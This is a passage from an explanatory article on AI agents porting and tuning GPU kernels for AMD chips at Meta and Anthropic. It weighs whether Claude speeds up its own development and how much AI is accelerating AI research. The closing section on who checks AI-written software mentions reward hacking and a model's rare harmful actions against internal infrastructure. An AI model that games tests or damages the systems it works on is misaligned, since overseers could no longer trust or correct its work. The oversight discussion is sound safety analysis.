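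Sharpe and colleagues attribute their short porting time to the design of their software, which keeps nearly all chip-specific code in a few kernels, and don't mention AI agents. Anthropic had also divided its software into parts that can move between chips. A short porting time is therefore weak evidence of what agents contribute unless it comes with an estimate of how long the same team would have taken without them. Anthropic estimated that its port would have taken 6 to 12 months without agents, which suggests that its software was harder to move than Modular's or that its estimate covered a larger job.

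### Meta's recommendation models

The most detailed account of a move from Nvidia to AMD comes from Meta. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains its recommendation models on tens of thousands of AMD MI350X GPUs. These models predict which posts or advertisements a user will respond to. The study compares the MI350X, an air-cooled version of the MI355X, with Nvidia's B200.

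Meta started with AMD's tools for converting CUDA code. Where the converted code didn't compile, agents read the error messages and made changes until it did. The agents also wrote substitutes for specialized Nvidia libraries that had no AMD equivalent. The programs then ran, but many were slow, and engineers from Meta and AMD later changed almost every layer of the software.

| Change | Reported result |
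|---|---|
| A formula that chooses a matrix kernel in microseconds, in place of long tests | 93% of the speed that exhaustive testing achieves |
| Rewritten communication between GPUs | From half the speed of Nvidia's library to within 10–15% of it |
| Larger batches and other uses of the MI350X's extra memory | 26% faster training of one model |
| Short bursts above the normal power limit | 3–6% faster training |
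| An agent's rewrite of one attention kernel | 25% faster training of the model that uses it |

An MI350X contains eight compute chips in one package, and they have to coordinate when thousands of threads add to the same number in memory. A kernel that does this a lot can be more than ten times slower than on a B200. Meta had this problem in a kernel that counts invalid entries in its data. The engineers changed it so that each block of 1,024 threads first adds up its own count and then makes a single addition to the shared total. This cut the number of slow additions from a million to about a thousand. With 10 percent of entries invalid, the kernel's time fell from 9.0 to 2.1 milliseconds.

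The engineers then wrote the method down as reusable instructions for agents. An agent found the same fault in the attention kernel and cut its time from 32 to 14 milliseconds. The kernel had taken twice as long as on a B200 and was now 15 to 20 percent faster. Meta's agents succeeded with more than 80 percent of the dozens of kernels they worked on. The results were close to an expert's, and development took about a tenth of the time.

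Agents clearly saved Meta a lot of specialist work, but they were not the main source of the speedup on at least one model. After all the changes, a model that ranks users' feeds trained 1.5 times as fast. Better use of memory, which engineers planned, accounts for a factor of 1.26, and all the kernel work, by people and agents together, accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.19.

Meta's Zhang and colleagues don't say how much work their project took in total, but their paper has 58 authors, 12 of them from AMD. Anthropic's work took one engineer a weekend. Much of the difference comes from the companies' different goals. Meta needed training runs that stay reliable on thousands of GPUs, so its engineers also had to build monitoring tools and find GPUs that occasionally return wrong numbers without crashing. The rate of failed training runs on Meta's AMD GPUs has more than halved from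 its peak and is still approaching the rate on its Nvidia GPUs.

#### AMD against Nvidia at Meta

Across ten production models, with equal numbers of GPUs and equal batch sizes, the MI350X averaged 101.2 percent of the B200's training speed. The results ranged from 82 to 130 percent. AMD's weakest point was matrix multiplication, which took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as on the B200. The model at 82 percent relied on a number format that the MI350X lacks and has to emulate with three multiplications. On other models, AMD offset the slower matrix multiplication with faster attention kernels and, in some cases, faster communication.

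Meta limits its B200s to 750 watts so that it can cool them with air, while Nvidia's standard version and the MI350X both run at 1,000. At equal power limits, the B200 would probably have been faster on average. But Meta is comparing the GPUs as it uses them, and it could also gain from the MI350X's larger memory, which allows bigger batches. These raised one model's speed on the MI350X from 94 to 110 percent of its speed on the B200.

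Meta says that the MI350X costs less overall, including power, and that this determines which GPU it installs. This is the best evidence so far that buyers choose on cost once the software is good enough. But it comes from a company with exceptional resources, and from recommendation models, which differ a lot from language models. Zhang and colleagues report training language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs, but give no comparison with Nvidia at that scale. In their tests of smaller standard models, AMD was still 30 percent slower on the kernels that PyTorch generates for transformers, the type of network behind Claude.

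Meta is extending the work to AMD's next generation, and AMD says engineers from both companies are already testing Helios together. But Shan and colleagues report that most of Meta's order is for a half-size MI455X designed for recommendation models, and that Meta's language-model lab has no interest in it. Success with one kind of model therefore doesn't mean that other teams, even within Meta, will want the same GPU.

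### Nvidia has agents too

Huang told Patel that Nvidia, too, uses "a ton of AI" to create its kernels. Ankit Patel, who leads Nvidia's developer relations, said in August that coding agents speed up CUDA development and let Nvidia test it at a larger scale, according to 凤凰网科技. In The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says his engineers would rather build agents than write code*, Huang says that all his software engineers prefer building agents to writing Python. None of these statements includes a measured result.

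Nvidia may even get more out of its agents, because it has far more GPUs for them to test code on than AMD does.

AI agents could still help AMD more, even if both companies have equally good ones. Suppose a fast kernel reaches AMD's GPUs six months after Nvidia's, and agents make both companies ten times as fast. The delay would shrink to about 18 days, which hardly matters to a buyer who will keep the GPUs for years. AMD's task is also easier when it is catching up, because its agents can check a new kernel against one that already works on Nvidia's hardware, while Nvidia's agents have to find improvements that nobody has made yet.

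Shan and colleagues say AMD's open-source code is another advantage because agents can read and change it. AMD has also made the MI455X more like Nvidia's GPUs, with a simpler arrangement of caches and a unit for moving data into on-chip memory that is almost identical to Nvidia's. Kernel designs that depend on such a unit should be easier for both agents and people to port to AMD.

Other companies can use agents in the same way. Meta's engineers used their method for avoiding slow shared additions on MTIA, the company's own AI chip. It made one type of kernel about 10 times as fast, and 65 times as fast in the best case. Google has spent years writing software for its own chips, and OpenAI has shown that its models can generate system code, but The Next Web gives no speed figures for either. If moving software becomes easy for everyone, AMD's customers can leave as easily as Nvidia's. Meta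 or Anthropic could use the same agents to move from AMD to Amazon's or Google's chips, or back to Nvidia's.

### From one GPU to a whole rack

Agents have mostly succeeded on single kernels and single servers, but Shan and colleagues argue that Nvidia's real lead is now in running large models across dozens of GPUs, which is increasingly common. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 256 experts. On eight GPUs, each GPU holds 32 of them, while on 64 GPUs each holds only four and has more memory left for users' requests. Nvidia reports that spreading a related model across more GPUs produced up to 2.28 times as much output per GPU. Open software for Nvidia GPUs has combined this method with separate servers for prefill and decode since early 2024. The first public AMD version appeared in January 2026.

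An agent can help write that software, but it can't change the hardware it runs on. Nvidia designs the switches that connect the GPUs in its racks. AMD has to buy its switches from Broadcom, the only company that sells one fast enough. AMD uses 432 of the 512 connections on each switch. According to Shan and colleagues, signals from the MI455X fade so much on the way to the switch that a rack needs more than 550 extra chips to restore them. These chips add cost and make every rack slower to set up.

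Faster coding would not have prevented some of AMD's delays. AMD used to maintain its own copy of NIXL, Nvidia's open-source library for moving the KV cache between servers. At a conference session in March 2026, SemiAnalysis staff asked whether Nvidia would accept AMD's changes into the original, and the maintainers said yes. AMD proposed its first change in May, and Nvidia merged it on 4 June. AMD might have avoided a good deal of duplicate work by asking earlier.

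In September, a few months after agents supposedly rebuilt CUDA for its chips, d-Matrix agreed to put its next generation of chips into Nvidia's racks and connect them through Nvidia's network. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia Is Funding the Chip Startup Built to Beat It* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia also plans to buy a stake in the company. The importance of the rack may also explain d-Matrix's decision, since it would have had less reason to join its competitor if software had been its only obstacle.

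Weak software for this kind of work can outweigh any discount on the chips. In the August test where Nvidia was up to five times cheaper on GLM 5.3, Quilici and colleagues calculate that Nvidia would have remained cheaper even if AMD's chips were free. Suppose AMD's cost per token is $5 and Nvidia's is $1. If power, buildings and other running costs make up a quarter of AMD's $5, AMD would still cost $1.25 with free hardware, which is more than Nvidia's $1.

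Nvidia's software has similar gaps, though. The 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 is too big for a single B200 server, so vLLM had to split it across several, and until recently vLLM couldn't use a small draft model to speed up answers in that setup. AMD's MI355X, which has more memory, was well ahead on Kimi K3 for a time, even though AMD's kernels had failed on long conversations in the first week after the model's release. This broadly fits the argument that when both companies' software is immature, a hardware advantage such as extra memory can decide which chip performs better.

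### Anthropic and everyone else

Huang told Patel that Anthropic is "a unique instance, not a trend" when explaining why it had bought so many of Google's and Amazon's chips. He claimed that use of those chips would not be growing at all without Anthropic. Applied to AMD, this is at least partly wrong. Meta says it has deployed hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs for inference, and models that can run on them make up over 60 percent of its production model types, weighted by resource use.

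But Anthropic and Meta are unusual customers. Each writes much of its own software, employs kernel specialists and can spread the cost of porting software over a very large number of GPUs. If making AMD's GPUs usable takes $5 million of engineering, that adds $50 per GPU for a company that buys 100,000 and $5,000 per GPU for one that buys 1,000. In principle, agents should help smaller buyers most because they reduce this fixed cost, but a smaller buyer still needs someone who can tell whether the agent's code is right.

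Most companies will therefore wait until AMD support works in vLLM or SGLang. ATOM is AMD's fastest engine, but Quilici and colleagues say that most AI labs don't want it in production because it lacks too many features. They name one advertising unit at Alibaba as the exception. Improvements that AMD's agents make only in ATOM don't help the companies waiting for vLLM or SGLang.

In his strongest argument, Huang says cloud companies rent most of their Nvidia GPUs to outside customers, so they want hardware that almost anyone can use. Patel objected that much of that demand comes from a few AI labs, which can make other chips work. If a few labs do account for most of the demand, agents could put pressure on Nvidia's prices within a couple of hardware generations. If most of it comes from thousands of smaller companies, Nvidia is safe until the public software for AMD is dependable enough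 that those customers don't need to think about which GPU they are renting.

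## Is Claude speeding up its own development by improving the chips it runs on?

Anthropic plans to train and run Claude on the same AMD GPUs whose software Claude is helping to improve. If Claude's changes let those GPUs do more work, Anthropic can use the extra capacity to develop the next Claude, which may be even better at improving the software. Papermaster, AMD's technology chief, calls this a "virtuous cycle". The cycle's effect on Claude's development is probably small so far, since AMD's GPUs supply only part of Anthropic's computing power and the first large batch doesn't arrive until 2027.

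### How much could the loop add?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AMD GPUs supply a fifth of a lab's computing power and that better software makes them 25 percent more productive. Of every 100 units of computing power, 80 come from other chips and 20 from AMD. The 20 become 25, so the total rises to 105:

total gain = AMD's share × gain on AMD's GPUs = 0.2 × 25% = 5%

A fifth is in the right range for Anthropic. AMD would supply up to 19 percent of the gigawatts in Anthropic's arrangements with AMD, Amazon and Google, but Anthropic also uses Nvidia's GPUs, so AMD's actual share should be lower. The 25 percent is a guess, and AMD's agents have done better than that on some models and worse on mature code.

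Only part of the extra capacity would go into research, because the GPUs also have to serve customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic will deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs for Claude* reports that Tom Brown wants to match each workload to the hardware best suited to it. AMD's share of training could therefore be much larger or smaller than its share of the electricity. Serving customers more cheaply helps research only if Anthropic moves the freed GPUs to research or spends the savings on it.

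More computing power also doesn't speed up research in proportion, because researchers still have to think of experiments and interpret them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power matter equally:

speed of research = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With 5 percent more computing power and the same labour, research goes about 2.5 percent faster. A year's work would take nine days less.

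Claude may help Anthropic more by making AMD's GPUs usable sooner than by making them faster. In the same example, a lab with 80 units of compute from other chips gains 25 percent when it can add AMD's 20. If an agent finishes the software six months earlier, the lab gets that extra compute for six more months. This assumes the GPUs would otherwise have sat idle, but Anthropic could instead have started the work earlier with more engineers or bought other chips.

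### Why the next round may be smaller

A 5 percent gain in computing power creates a feedback loop only if it makes the next gain larger than it would have been. Suppose, generously, that 5 percent more computing power produces a Claude that is 5 percent better at tuning kernels. If the old Claude would have improved performance on AMD's GPUs by a further 25 percent, the new one would improve it by 26.25 percent. The feedback would therefore raise the next increase in total computing power from 5 percent to 5.25 percent.

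The chip's rated speed also limits how much kernel tuning can achieve. In SemiAnalysis's 2024 tests, the MI300X reached 47 percent of its rated speed in matrix multiplication. Three successive gains of 25 percent would raise that to 92 percent, and a fourth would require an impossible 115 percent. In practice the gains would shrink earlier, because even well-tuned chips don't sustain their rated speed.

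The total gain from repeated rounds depends on how each round's gain compares with the one before. The table starts from the same illustrative 5 percent.

| Size of each gain | First three rounds | Total gain after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half the previous one | 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% | 10% |
| Same as the previous one | 5%, 5%, 5% | 63% |
| 1.2 times the previous one | 5%, 6%, 7.2% | 233% |

Tuning the same kernels on the same chip belongs in the top row. Even the middle row shows steady growth, which would accelerate only if the rounds also became shorter. If each round took six months, ten rounds would add about 10 percent a year over five years, which is little for a lab that is buying gigawatts of new hardware.

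Better algorithms can raise output even after kernels have reached the chip's maximum speed. A model that needs half as many operations for an equally good answer doubles the output of every chip it runs on. The sparse attention in MiniMax M3 reduces the number of operations by skipping most of the earlier text.

Claude could also contribute to its own development through better hardware, since new chips raise the performance limit and AMD already uses agents in parts of chip design. But a chip must be designed, manufactured and installed before it can train anything, and engineers then have to rewrite many of the kernels they tuned for the previous one. AMD plans roughly one new generation a year, so this slower loop can't repeat much more often than that.

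### What the AMD case supports

Discussions of AI that improves AI often mix up three different claims:

| Claim | Evidence from AMD and Anthropic |
|---|---|
| AI does engineering work on the systems that AI runs on | Strong: Claude wrote or ported nearly all the kernels for one bring-up, and GEAK uses it to tune others |
| This work makes AI progress faster | Weak: it saves labour and computing power, but nobody has measured the effect on later models |
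| The progress feeds on itself | None so far |

AI is also doing this kind of engineering work outside AMD. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model autonomously made several efficiency gains in its own serving system. But even if agents wrote every kernel a lab uses, the lab might not progress any faster if something other than kernels was limiting it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the self-sustaining version into steps. A more capable model does more research work, which has to increase total research effort even though experiments also need computing power. The increased effort then has to produce a more capable model. The loop accelerates without new hardware only if these steps together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Davidson thinks recent evidence makes such an "intelligence explosion" more likely but "far from inevitable", partly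 because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

As agents supply more research labour, labs will have more ideas than GPUs to test them on. AMD's software matters most for easing that shortage. If computing power became the only limit, a 5 percent gain in it would make research 5 percent faster instead of 2.5 percent. The work on ROCm could therefore become more valuable to Anthropic as Claude improves, even if the gains on each chip get smaller.

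### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence on AI's overall effect comes from outside the AMD collaboration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that Anthropic normally keeps secret. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team worked for 11 weeks, examining computing use, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

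METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. That also makes AMD's software work an unlikely cause, since better GPU software would help mainly by providing more computing power.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, according to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally contributes half and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast. In her simple model, where labour counts for only half of research, the labour needed rises with the square of that speed-up, to four to nine times as much. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she guesses that the labour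 multiplier is now around ten.

That guess is close to the 12-fold gain from internal models that Anthropic's staff report informally, but self-reports are unreliable. In July, METR (2026) cited estimates of about four times from the Mythos Preview system card and about two times from its own survey work, and advised caution with both. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive, though Kwa adds that others at METR disagree. More code helps little if researchers spend their time waiting for results or have no better ideas to test.

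By Cotra's formula, ten times the labour would make research about 3.2 times as fast, while the illustrative gain from AMD's software would make it 1.025 times as fast. If Claude is speeding up its own development, it is doing so mostly by helping Anthropic's researchers directly.

#### Doubts about the doubling

The measured acceleration depends on the method. Lorica gives 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. The headline figure uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, and that the continuing acceleration shows only when internal models are included.

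The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have received the same one-time boost later, in which case its speedup need not have come from AI doing research.

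This fits the lower figure of 1.4 for the industry as a whole. It also partly fits METR's account, in which factors other than AI played a larger role in late 2025. METR bases its view of the current pace on further evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Outsiders can't check whether 80 percent is right, but METR's judgment deserves considerable weight because it is an independent evaluator that saw the data.

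#### OpenAI's falling loss

A second piece of evidence comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text before it learns to act as an assistant. The usual measure is loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's codebase that the models had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

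AI researchers could have caused the steep slope, but so could a delayed catch-up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of human research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March, code-named Spud, in similar terms. If gw is right, the slope should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

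The loss figures also measure only part of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own curve and stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend while the ECI doesn't. METR's researchers suspect that models differ in how well they use a longer answer to reach a better result. The 7.1 is therefore a poor estimate of how much faster the capabilities of OpenAI's models are improving.

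#### Can a model choose good experiments?

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the skill of getting more research out of the same GPU, which matters directly for the loop. They set eight AI research problems, such as curating training data. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran them. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one Nvidia H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt was the baseline.

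The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score. Claude would need about 17 hours to match an expert who used the full 40. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but even the low end is a larger gain than the 5 percent from AMD's software in the example. The gain would also apply to experiments on every kind of chip.

This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout both periods. Newer models match an expert's result much sooner, but how far they eventually surpass it is improving no faster than before. The trend in final scores may matter more for AI that speeds up its own development, because a lab eventually needs discoveries that its people would not have made.

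Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick, easily checked results, much like kernel tuning. Models do worse when nobody can simply measure the answer. On TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark, models pick the better of two proposals for safety research. Humans agree with its labels an estimated 77 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Baig, Joren and Benton reported 60 percent for the best model in August.

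### Faster research, slower effects

Even if progress inside the labs speeds up, the rest of the world may not change as fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI transformative but expect human and organizational change to limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities do. They think judging the prospects for self-improving AI requires evidence, and have founded a research organization partly to gather it.

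Their argument concerns AI's effects on society, so it doesn't contradict METR's finding about a single lab. Anthropic could double its pace while hospitals and government offices take years to reorganize their work. Mowshowitz emphasizes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

The AMD collaboration has involved both fast work and delays. Claude's weekend of work on the MI355X shows how quickly a task can go when one engineer can just start it. At AMD, agents had to wait for test GPUs, and a shared library stayed split for months until somebody asked Nvidia whether it would accept changes. Papermaster expects AMD to be limited less by its ability to carry out work and more by the quality of its ideas and the speed of its decisions. For example, an agent that writes a kernel in an afternoon saves little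 time if AMD takes a month to decide whether to release it.

### Who checks the software underneath?

Every model that runs on a GPU depends on kernels and drivers. If Claude writes them, a mistake can affect later versions of Claude, other companies' models, and any model that monitors the others. The AITER kernel that reduced DeepSeek-R1's maths score to zero left the model's writing fluent, and a smaller error could go unnoticed for much longer. Reward hacking is another reason for people to understand what the tests measure before relying on them.

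Anthropic took a new precaution with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it later credited with the AMD kernels. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developers intend) before staff could use it widely, to make sure it would not damage internal infrastructure. The early version passed the review.

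Such a review covers a model's general behaviour, so engineers still have to check the code it writes. In the system card, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model up to then, but warns that the model's rare harmful actions can be very concerning and that current methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems. A company that lets such systems write its infrastructure therefore needs safeguards that work even when the model doesn't behave as expected.

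Anthropic addresses the wider loop in its risk reports, where it assesses whether AI has greatly accelerated research. In April, the company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Outside reviewers have been more doubtful. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

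By August, AI had sped up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to the company's public risk report, as quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

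These thresholds measure the overall pace of research and would not reveal a bad kernel, so the GPU code needs its own review. Anthropic has an advantage here because it runs Claude on chips from four suppliers. It can run the same inputs on an AMD GPU and another company's chip, then investigate any difference that rounding doesn't explain. Outsiders can inspect the parts of ROCm that AMD publishes, but not Anthropic's private kernels.

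Kaplan writes that developers must avoid AI that repeatedly improves itself without human oversight. Pachocki has proposed that labs adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss would reflect extra capacity from AMD's GPUs if Anthropic used it to pretrain a better model, but not if Anthropic used it for reinforcement learning or to run more copies of Claude as researchers, so labs would need to track those uses separately.
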